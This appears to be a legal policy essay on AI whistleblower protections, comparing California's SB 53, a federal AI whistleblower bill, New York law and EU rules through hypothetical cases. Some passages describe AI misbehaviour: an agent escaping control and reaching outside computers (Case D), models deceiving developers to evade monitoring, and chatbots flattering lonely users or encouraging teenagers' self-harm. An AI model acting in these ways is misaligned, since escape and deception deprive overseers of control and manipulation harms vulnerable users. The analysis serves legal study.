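In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg criticise California for protecting only reports of catastrophic risk. They say disclosures in 2024 revealed much broader problems, including bias in hiring, the energy costs of data centres, and damage to children's mental health. Under a rule that covers only catastrophic risk, many people who know about these harms would stay silent because they could lose their jobs for speaking up.

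A biased hiring tool harms people now, and a rule that covers only disasters gives their losses no weight. Lawyers who represent whistleblowers have a professional interest in wider protection, but this argument does not depend on that interest.

Katyal adds that insiders matter particularly for discrimination because rejected applicants do not know how the software scored other people, and the company can keep the code and data from them as trade secrets. Employees may be the only people who can compare the results for men and women. She cites figures showing that employee tips led to nearly 40% of initial fraud detections, compared with 16.5% for internal audits and 13.4% for management review. Tips are likely to matter even more when victims cannot detect the harm themselves, though discrimination by software may differ from fraud because no one has to intend it and many employees may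 never see it.

A rule that protected only warnings of catastrophe would also make employees sort their concerns before raising them. In June 2026 a former engineer sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in California. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok. If his account is true, xAI could say under such a rule that it had fired him for the complaints about bias.

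The main objection to a wide category is that it would let staff leak trade secrets whenever they disliked a decision. Katyal takes this seriously, quoting a judge's remark that whistleblower policy does not entitle disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of proprietary documents. She also accepts that source code alone reveals little about bias, because investigators must run the program on data. A useful disclosure about a hiring tool may therefore include applicants' personal records as well as the code.

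Her answer is to restrict who can receive the information, as the federal trade secret immunity does. It lets an employee tell officials and lawyers, who have their own duties of secrecy. An employee in Case A could give the evidence to a civil rights agency without handing the code to a competitor. This is a good reply for discrimination, which officials already have the power to investigate. It works less well for a lawful product that an employee thinks is harmful, because no agency may have authority over it.

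### The case for singling out catastrophe

The philosophical argument for treating catastrophe differently is based on reversibility. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live for a very long time, while extinction would end that future.

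Parfit's reasoning bears on whistleblowing, though he was not writing about it. If an employee wrongly stays silent about a biased tool, someone else may expose it later and a court may compensate the victims, but nobody could correct the mistake if the silence allowed human extinction. That difference may justify accepting weaker evidence, or more false alarms, when the possible loss is permanent.

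Someone who prioritizes present victims could object that this reasoning lets speculation outweigh the suffering of people already being harmed. A large enough loss multiplied by almost any probability will exceed the harm in Case A, even if the probability is little better than a guess. This objection is strong when attention or money is scarce, but weaker here because the law can protect both an employee who warns about a pathogen and one who reports bias.

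The risk of leaks that Bullock and Arnold see in too broad a law is also a practical argument for a high threshold. Beiermeister's objection to erotica shows how hard it would be to draw the line. Some people consider such a product harmful, while others consider it a legitimate choice for adults. If every employee who considered it harmful could reveal the company's plans, its confidentiality agreements would protect little. A high threshold prevents this by leaving ordinary product decisions to managers and, where they have acted, legislators.

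But people can also use a catastrophe rule to pursue policy disagreements. An employee who opposes a release can describe it as a step towards losing control of AI, and it is hard to prove her wrong. In Case A, by contrast, anyone with the data can check whether the software ranks equally qualified women lower. So the size of the alleged harm does little to screen out weak complaints unless the rule also tests the evidence.

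The possibility of catastrophe is a strong reason to act urgently and tolerate uncertainty, but a much weaker reason to deny protection to disclosures about every other harm.

### Why a report of bias may have better legal protection

American law often makes less severe harms easier to report. Discrimination in hiring is usually illegal, so the employee in Case A can report a violation. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by sex. The company in Case A might argue that it only sells the software and its customers do the hiring, but in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that a software supplier had acted as an agent of the employers using its product.

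The employee does not have to win that argument, because California's general whistleblower statute requires only a reasonable belief that the company is breaking the law. Katyal stresses that "law" has a broad meaning in the trade secret immunity, arguably including the FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and several privacy statutes. She also warns that employees often cannot tell whether conduct is unlawful. The employee in Case A is better placed than most, because her managers know the software favours men.

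An evaluator in Case C may have no violation to report, like the employee in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack hypothetical. Sayidali and colleagues raise the same doubt about an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face escape and warned a government body. Yet a complaint about one biased hiring decision might well have qualified for protection.

This asymmetry is understandable, because legislators banned discrimination after long experience of it and have no comparable experience of an AI system causing mass deaths. SB 53 now covers some warnings of catastrophe, but it leaves a gap for harms that are too small to count as catastrophic and not clearly illegal.

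### Lawful manipulation and other harms in the gap

A company might design a chatbot to flatter lonely users because flattery keeps them talking, and its own research might show that some of them withdraw from their friends. If the company has made no false claims and no specific statute forbids the design, an employee may have nothing illegal to report. Many of the images Jones complained about raise the same problem, since offensive pictures are often legal.

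This gap can change as officials bring new cases. In October 2026 the attorney general of Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Eight other states filed coordinated lawsuits against the company on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta, the owner of Facebook. A court may still reject these accusations.

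The lawsuits could still help an employee in Case B, because her belief that the company is breaking consumer protection law looks more reasonable when several attorneys general have made similar allegations against a competitor. California also has a more specific law, SB 243, which since January 2026 has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the chatbot falls under that law and the company has no such protocol, the employee can report a violation. Her legal position is less certain if the company has a protocol that sometimes fails, even though the injuries to the teenagers are the same.

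Her moral case is stronger than her legal one. The harm is severe and already happening, and some of it may be permanent, although the number of victims is small.

### The European approach

The European Union also ties protection to breaches of law, but its AI law forbids or regulates more of these harms. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the Directive to infringements of the Act itself. The Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, so an employee does not always have to show that her company violated their exact wording.

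The Act also contains a broad list of "serious incidents", which certain companies must report to the authorities. The definition covers:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights; and
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The same list can therefore include both discrimination and death. However, the definition governs what companies must report and does not set a harm threshold for employees. An employee needs information about a breach, but the breach may be minor and may not have caused an incident.

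Case A shows a difficulty with this approach. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires its developers to examine their data for bias. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, an employee cannot rely on a breach of those duties. She would have to find a breach in another field the Directive covers, such as data protection, or use national law, which in some countries protects a wider range of reports.

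The employee in Case B may have an easier route. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age, in ways that materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm. She could argue that a chatbot encouraging teenagers to injure themselves has that effect, even if nobody designed it to. The ban applies less clearly to the flattering chatbot. If it only makes lonely people spend more time online, the company can say that the harm is not "significant", and the employee would again have to argue that it is serious enough.

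## A number in the statute: California's catastrophic-risk threshold

California defines "serious enough" partly with numbers. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets some employees of frontier developers warn the authorities about a danger even if no law has been broken. The danger must be one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Whether a disclosure qualifies often depends on the wording around these figures.

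### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the definition for whistleblowers in the Labor Code, the part of state law that governs employment. A catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material". The Act does not say how probable that is.
- The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) would "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the only cause.
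- More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or property damage would exceed $1 billion. A fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage.
- The harm would arise from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model would follow one of three pathways. It would give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

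The Act excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify. A model's output does not count if people could find substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to that last exclusion because the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful federal activity and still did lasting damage to people's health.

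An employee who has found a catastrophic risk must also have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from that risk. If an AI agent stole $2 billion from banks, the theft might meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but a company could argue that the loss was purely financial and endangered nobody's health or safety.

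### Who may report, and to whom

Only a "covered employee" can use the catastrophic-risk protection. The Act defines her as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and lists four kinds of incident:

- death, injury or property loss after unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
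- death or injury from loss of control of a model; and
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A covered employee can report a catastrophe that has not yet happened. The list of incidents describes her job, and the Act sets out separately what she may report. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened, and this has caused confusion. The San Francisco Public Press, a news outlet, reported that employees who warn of a danger before it injures anyone generally have no protection.

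It is unclear how many people the definition covers. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because they all address the risk of unauthorised access. A narrow reading could include only the safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the question may end up in court. AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangers. Contractors have no protection on either reading, unless a court accepts that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract is really an employee.

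Estimates of how many companies the Act covers also differ. On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI was also a "large frontier developer", meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, which brings heavier duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of large developers at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The counts may differ because the Act's coverage depends on how much computing a company used in training, which outsiders often cannot verify. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

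A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin and LawAI doubt that "federal authority" clearly includes a member of Congress. This part of SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, outside researchers or the general public, however grave or imminent the danger. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 partly concerns their work with outside researchers.

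SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from adopting or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these disclosures to the permitted recipients. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, notes that this stops companies from defeating the protection with a broad confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement. The Act neither overrides the contract of an employee who takes the same evidence to a newspaper nor protects that employee.

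The Public Press points out that the Act does not mention cancelling an employee's equity, which OpenAI threatened to do in its old exit agreements. A court might treat such a cancellation as retaliation, which the Act does not define.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share reports quarterly with their officers and directors, except those accused in the report. An employee needs only good faith, meaning honest belief, to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI warns that an employee could use the channel honestly, fall short of reasonable cause, and have no claim under this part of the Act if the company identified and punished her.

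### Reporting a violation of the Act

An employee who cannot show a catastrophic risk may still be able to report that her company has broken SB 53. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee, whatever her job, who has reasonable cause to believe the law was broken and reports it to a government or law enforcement agency. She does not have to estimate how many people might die.

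SB 53 imposes several duties on frontier developers. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, though the Act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and may not misrepresent their compliance with it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

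These duties let employees correct a company's public claims about safety, which LawAI regards as a major gain. How much employees gain depends on what the company has promised, because each developer writes its own framework. The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the ban on false statements. In Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack hypothetical, the expected losses fall far short of $1 billion, and humans would be instructing the model. The company could therefore argue that its false statement about the test results did not concern "catastrophic risk". An employee might do better to show that the release broke a specific commitment in the framework, if the company is large enough to be required to have one.

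Outsiders have little way of knowing how often employees made reports under SB 53 in its first year. The Act exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General must publish anonymised, combined information about the reports every year, but only from 1 January 2027.

### How legislators drew the line

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding AI safety bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report problems even when no one has broken the law.

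Wiener's new bill initially protected more people and more kinds of warning than the final Act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the earlier text on 16 July in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and the table compares that text with the law Newsom signed.

| | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths or serious injuries** | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| **How the harm arises** | A single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "A single incident" |
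| **Cyberattacks** | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| **Employees who may report a catastrophic risk** | All | Those responsible for critical safety incidents |
| **Outside evaluators** | The company may not silence them by contract | No protection |

The committee explained that a high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". Halving the required number of victims lowered that threshold, but the other changes in the table made protection harder to get. Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" may matter more than the lower number, because harm that builds up over many separate events no longer counts, however many people die.

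It is not clear who asked for the change from 100 to 50. The 2 September version of the bill already used 50, and the California Legislature's analysis of that version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), does not explain the change.

More is known about the late change that limited who can report. The Public Press compared the drafts and found that the restrictive wording entered the bill between 2 and 5 September. On 11 September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors and the narrower definitions among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought the companies had a point, because the more people the law protected, the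 more of them might use it unfairly.

The Public Press could not establish who wrote the new wording. Wiener said he did not remember the details, and his office said it could not name the people and organisations involved. The Senate's rules committee released letters about the bill but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener's staff confirmed discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before publicly supporting the bill. This shows that the industry had influence, but not that either organisation asked for the definition of a covered employee.

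### The four test cases under SB 53

The hiring tool in Case A falls far short of the threshold. Its unfair rankings cause no physical injury and follow none of the three pathways, and a company that sells recruitment software is probably not a frontier developer. The employee loses little, because she can report a violation of discrimination law under the general statute.

The employee in Case B has more reason to complain about the definition. The chatbot has harmed a few teenagers in separate conversations, so the case has too few victims and does not involve a single incident. It probably fails the pathway requirement as well, because encouraging self-harm is not clearly murder or assault. If the company's records showed 500 injured teenagers, the other two problems would remain. Gantt gives a similar example of an employee who discloses that AI models contribute to psychotic episodes,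 and he thinks her report would probably not qualify either.

Case C fits the Act best. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is on the Act's list, an epidemic could easily kill more than 50 people, and an evaluator on the company's staff is almost certainly a covered employee. But the Act sets a numerical threshold only for the size of the harm, and the evaluators in Case C disagree about its probability. A court would have to decide whether a 1% chance of disaster is "material". It could reasonably say yes when the disaster involves a mass-casualty weapon, and an evaluator with documented test results has a good argument that she had reasonable cause.

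The company might reply that the model only repeats published science, which the Act excludes. The July committee analysis suggests an answer, which is that a model can combine information about deadly pathogens and guide the user through making one, while a search engine can direct the user to that information. If the evaluator wins that argument, the Act protects her when she reports to the Attorney General. It would not protect an outside contractor who ran the same test with the same result.

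She might also have a violation to report if the company published the 1% estimate as though nobody disputed it. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model, so leaving out the higher estimate could be misleading. The company would have a defence if it honestly and reasonably believed the lower estimate.

The agent in Case D evaded control and may have carried out a cyberattack on its own, so it followed two of the listed pathways, but it did not cause enough harm. The employee would need to show that the escape revealed a foreseeable and material risk of much greater harm, for instance because the same model was about to get access to a power grid. If she knows only that the agent reached some outside computers and did little damage, her report probably does not meet the threshold.

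The company may not have had to report the escape either. The enacted law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July version also counted financial loss or property damage, so it could have applied if the outside organisations had to pay for repairs. Under the final text, the company would have to report the escape only if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk, during a test not designed to provoke that behaviour.

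### Cases near the line

LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths is apparently not bad enough to report. A risk of exactly 50 would not qualify either, since the Act requires more than 50. In practice, few employees will need to estimate deaths that precisely. A pathogen that could kill 49 people could usually kill 51. Serious injuries also count, so an accident likely to kill 49 people and seriously injure two more would appear to qualify.

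The number matters most when there is a limit to how many people could be harmed. Suppose an AI agent controls safety equipment at a remote plant with 40 workers. An employee who believes the agent will evade control and kill all 40 cannot meet the threshold on deaths alone, however strong her evidence. Unless the accident could also cause $1 billion in damage, she would need to find a violation of some law.

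Hundreds of deaths may not meet the threshold if they happen separately. LawAI gives the example of one model threatening hundreds of lives through different channels at different times. The Act does not define "incident", so lawyers could dispute what counts as one. If a faulty software update caused a model to give lethal advice to thousands of people, an employee could argue that the update was the single incident. The company would reply that each conversation was a separate incident. Restoring the phrase "course of conduct" would largely settle the matter in the employee's favour.

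The cyberattack pathway excludes attacks by human criminals, however large. If a gang directs a model to shut down hospitals across the state and hundreds of patients could die, the attack doesn't qualify, because the gang is overseeing the model. It would qualify if the model carried it out alone. This distinction makes little sense as a measure of danger, since the patients are equally at risk either way. It may reflect a wish to focus on what is new about AI, but the July version treated making large cyberattacks easier as new too.

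### The case for a number, and the case against

A number can make a rule predictable. In the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's 5 September version, three business groups, including TechNet, asked for a "brightline threshold" so everyone would know which activities the law covered. They preferred existing law, which depends on whether an activity is illegal, and complained that people could interpret "specific and substantial danger" differently. Their worry is reasonable for research, where experts often disagree about what is risky.

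SB 53 only partly addresses that worry. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague even though it includes a number. The criticism is fair, since the Act sets no figure for what makes a risk "material" and no technical test for evading control. So an employee and her employer can agree that a disaster would kill thousands and still disagree about whether the law protects her warning.

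Supporters can also argue that a high threshold helped the bill pass. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, and Anthropic supported it. But the Senate had already approved an earlier version 37–0 before the September changes, and the three business groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. The bill's passage is therefore weak evidence that legislators needed the late restrictions to agree.

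Gandhi's concern about leaks is the most practical argument for a high threshold. But the Act already adopts Katyal's remedy of restricting who can receive the information. The Attorney General must also consider trade secrets and security before passing a report to other parts of government. With those limits, legislators could lower the threshold without exposing many more secrets to competitors.

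Critics mostly worry that the threshold will discourage people from reporting risks. LawAI expects a chilling effect because the harm from new AI systems is so hard to calculate, and Luskin predicts long and expensive litigation over each qualification in the definition. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the legal test, which requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but an employee deciding whether to risk her job may not trust a court to see the difference.

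The penalties do little to reassure her. LawAI notes that the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer's other violations of SB 53. She can also sue for damages. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The threshold is also far higher than those in comparable laws. LawAI calls a requirement of more than 50 deaths unprecedented, and contrasts it with New York's broader standard, which covers significant harm to even one person. The Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect reports of safety hazards without requiring a minimum number of deaths. SB 53 adds protection for the gravest risks and, under its own terms, leaves existing rights alone,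 but it doesn't help an employee concerned about something legal that falls short of a catastrophe.

Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article published before the bill became law, argues that the whistleblower rules are too generous. A covered employee who shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law can ask a court for an injunction that could stop the company from dismissing her, and an appeal does not suspend it. The article warns that someone facing an ordinary dismissal could use a weak claim as a "layoff shield". The Act reduces this risk by allowing companies to discipline employees for unrelated conduct, although a judge may need time to decide what is unrelated. Raising the death toll in the threshold would not solve the problem, because an employee acting in bad faith can allege a large catastrophe as easily as a small one.

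Adding a minimum probability to the definition would not obviously help either. If the minimum were 5%, the evaluators in Case C would disagree about whether the risk met it, even after reading the same test results.

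## "Substantial and specific danger": an open standard and the belief it requires

SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for harm. Other American laws that protect warnings about lawful dangers use an open phrase, "substantial and specific danger", and leave a court to decide afterwards whether a danger was serious enough. SB 53 also uses the phrase, with the adjectives reversed, but narrows it with its definition of catastrophic risk.

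### Where the phrase comes from

Congress used the phrase in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 and kept it in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The provision, section 2302(b)(8) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, forbids federal managers to punish an employee for disclosing information that she reasonably believes shows lawbreaking, serious mismanagement, serious waste of public money, misuse of official power or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board (2018), the tribunal that hears these employees' appeals, warns that the law can differ considerably from the everyday idea of a whistleblower. An employee can truthfully report something alarming and still have no legal protection.

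The Senate committee that reported the 1978 bill gave two examples. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would qualify, but an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained that the agency was doing too little for the environment would not. The engineer has to identify a particular system and what is wrong with it, but he does not have to show that the reactor will melt down.

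A 2013 statute later extended the phrase to private federal contractors, first as a pilot and permanently from 2016 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Some staff at AI companies that sell to the government may be able to use that statute, although Congress did not write it with AI in mind.

New York's version, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, used to require an employee to show that her employer had broken a law and that the violation created the danger. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), the state's highest court held that a reasonable belief in a violation was not enough. Since January 2022, the section has protected an employee who reasonably believes either that her employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and individual contractors.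 Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

Illinois uses the same phrase as New York and adds danger to employees, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. This would help the employee at the remote plant with 40 workers, whose warning SB 53 would not protect. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the guide published by AIWI, recommends New York's wording as the ideal and treats a numerical threshold like California's as an acceptable minimum. It also recommends dropping SB 53's list of pathways, so that a danger could qualify however it arose.

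### How courts read it

The leading interpretation comes from *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols parks, monuments and some major roads around Washington. In November 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force was short of money and officers. The department suspended her in December and dismissed her the following July.

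The Board at first rejected her claim, reasoning that she had merely disagreed with a policy on which reasonable people could differ. In 2008 the court held that the Board had applied the wrong test. A warning about public safety can qualify even if the danger results from a policy choice. This matters for AI because a decision to release a model is usually a policy choice that informed people can dispute.

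The court listed three factors for judging a danger:

- how likely the harm is;
- when it may occur; and
- what the harm would be.

It linked "specific" to the likelihood and timing of the harm, and "substantial" to its nature. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify, and a harm expected soon counts for much more than one expected in the distant future.

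One of Chambers's statements easily met the standard. She had said that traffic accidents were increasing on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court found that accidents are a serious danger, that she had named a cause, and that the harm was certain because it had already happened. Her expertise in public safety made her belief more reasonable, and her supervisor had acknowledged that police staffing could affect road safety.

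In an earlier case, *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), a psychologist at a federal prison camp had complained about its arrangements for watching suicidal inmates. The Federal Circuit held that the danger he described was too speculative because it was only one that might arise in the future. This seems harsh, since the point of such a watch is to act before an inmate dies. Chambers lost on a different point. She had told the reporter that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, and the court held that this figure alone revealed no danger.

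In other successful cases, injuries had already begun or the employee explained in detail how they would happen. One employee reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood and was exposing other workers to similar hazards. A designer of body armour reported that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the ones he had been told to design for. In *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2008), an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without suitable training in charge of safety management. The plan was still a proposal, but the court held that her detailed account was enough for the Board to hear her case.

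The three factors do not make the outcome easy to predict. In 2009 the Board's two members disagreed about the three statements the department had cited in one charge against Chambers. The chairman thought two of them were protected, while the vice chairman thought none were. In January 2011, more than seven years after the interview, the Board ordered the government to reinstate Chambers with back pay, as JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011) reports.

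### The federal AI bill

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would apply the phrase to the AI industry. Senator Grassley introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460. The bill would protect two categories of disclosure:

- **An "AI security vulnerability"** is any lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.
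- **An "AI violation"** is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill applies a harm threshold only to dangers that break no federal law and involve no security lapse. An employee could report a weak password on a server holding an advanced model without estimating what a thief might do with the model. But an employee who thinks the model itself could help kill people would have to show that the danger is substantial and specific, and that the company has handled it badly.

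Current and former employees and independent contractors could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act. Unlike the law that protected Chambers, the bill would not cover an interview with a newspaper. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it had not decided within 180 days, sue in federal court. If she won, she would be entitled to reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses.

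No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force her into arbitration first. Bullock and Arnold think this clearly resolves the problem of broad NDAs, but the rights don't help an employee who stays silent because she believes her NDA forbids reporting. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would therefore also bar companies from discouraging protected disclosures, following the SEC's Rule 21F-17. A company could then break the law merely by keeping a clause that employees might reasonably read as a ban on reporting.

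The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

Supporters have proposed several changes to what the bill covers and whom it protects. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws. As written, the bill would give no federal protection to a researcher who reported only that her employer had broken SB 53. Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful. Another amendment would cover staff at independent organisations that test models for AI companies. The testing organisation employs these staff, so the bill would probably not protect them against the company whose model they examined.

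In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposes letting employees report that a company ignored its own safety procedures. She argues that this would have covered concerns about rushed testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Employees could show that a test was missed more easily than they could establish the probability of a disaster. But a company could reduce its exposure by promising less. Bullock and Arnold raised this objection to an idea in the California draft report, which seemed to protect warnings about lawful risks only if the company had violated its own policy. The problem is smaller under Luskin's proposal because she would add company policies to the other grounds for protection, but companies would still have a reason to keep their safety policies vague.

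### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Federal employees have to identify only the danger, but the AI bill would also require an employee to identify an inadequate response to it. Gitau and colleagues say no comparable federal statute requires this, and they recommend deleting this requirement for three reasons. The employee would have to establish two things instead of one. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle the meaning. And a company accused of retaliation could argue that almost any step it had taken, however cosmetic, was an appropriate response.

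There is a reasonable case for keeping them. AI companies test their models to find dangers, and a good safety team will find many. If a team discovers that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, and the company blocks the release the next day, the public gains little from an employee then sending the test results to Congress. The clause reserves protection for cases in which someone has done something wrong. It also gives the company a chance to fix the problem before an employee discloses its confidential information, as De George's rule of thumb does.

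The first objection is also weaker than it sounds, because the bill protects an employee who reports what she "reasonably believes" to be a violation. She would need only reasonable grounds to think the company's response was inadequate, not proof. If the company had a secret plan to fix the problem, that should not count against her.

But the clause works badly for the first person who notices a danger. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw and tells her manager the same afternoon. The company has not failed to respond, because nobody else there knew about the flaw until she spoke. Read literally, the bill might not protect her, even though she did what a supporter of the clause would want. A company could also open an inquiry, leave it unfinished for six months, and still say in its defence that it is responding. The employee may not be able to see whether anyone is working on it.

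Congress could keep the purpose of the clause and avoid most of these results. It could protect every internal report of a substantial and specific danger. For reports to an outside authority, it could still require that the company had failed to respond. It could also make the company prove that its response was adequate, since the company has the records.

### How sure must an employee be?

Suppose an engineer reports that an update has made a chatbot tell users to stop taking their heart medication. A law could demand any of three levels of certainty from her:

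- **Honest belief.** She sincerely thinks the chatbot is doing this, even if she has carelessly misread the logs.
- **Reasonable belief.** Someone with similar knowledge could draw the same conclusion from the same logs, even if it later proves wrong.
- **Proof.** The chatbot really is giving this advice.

"Good faith" usually means that the person sincerely holds the belief, but some texts also require the belief to be reasonable. Illinois requires a "good faith belief", and the federal railway statute protects workers who report a hazardous condition "in good faith". The AI bill requires a reasonable belief, so Luskin makes its protection sound broader than it is by writing that an employee need only act in good faith to qualify.

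Under the Federal Circuit's test in *Chambers*, a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts, including those the employee could readily have found out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. So the engineer can be wrong, but she cannot ignore an explanation she could easily have checked. PEER's *Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*, a guide from the organisation whose lawyer argued Chambers's case, confirms that the disclosure does not have to be true.

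Ganz and Koch would compare the employee with a reasonable person of similar expertise. An evaluator who has spent a year testing models for biological risks would therefore find it easier to defend an alarming conclusion than a colleague in sales who had heard a rumour. She would also have less excuse for overlooking an obvious flaw in the test.

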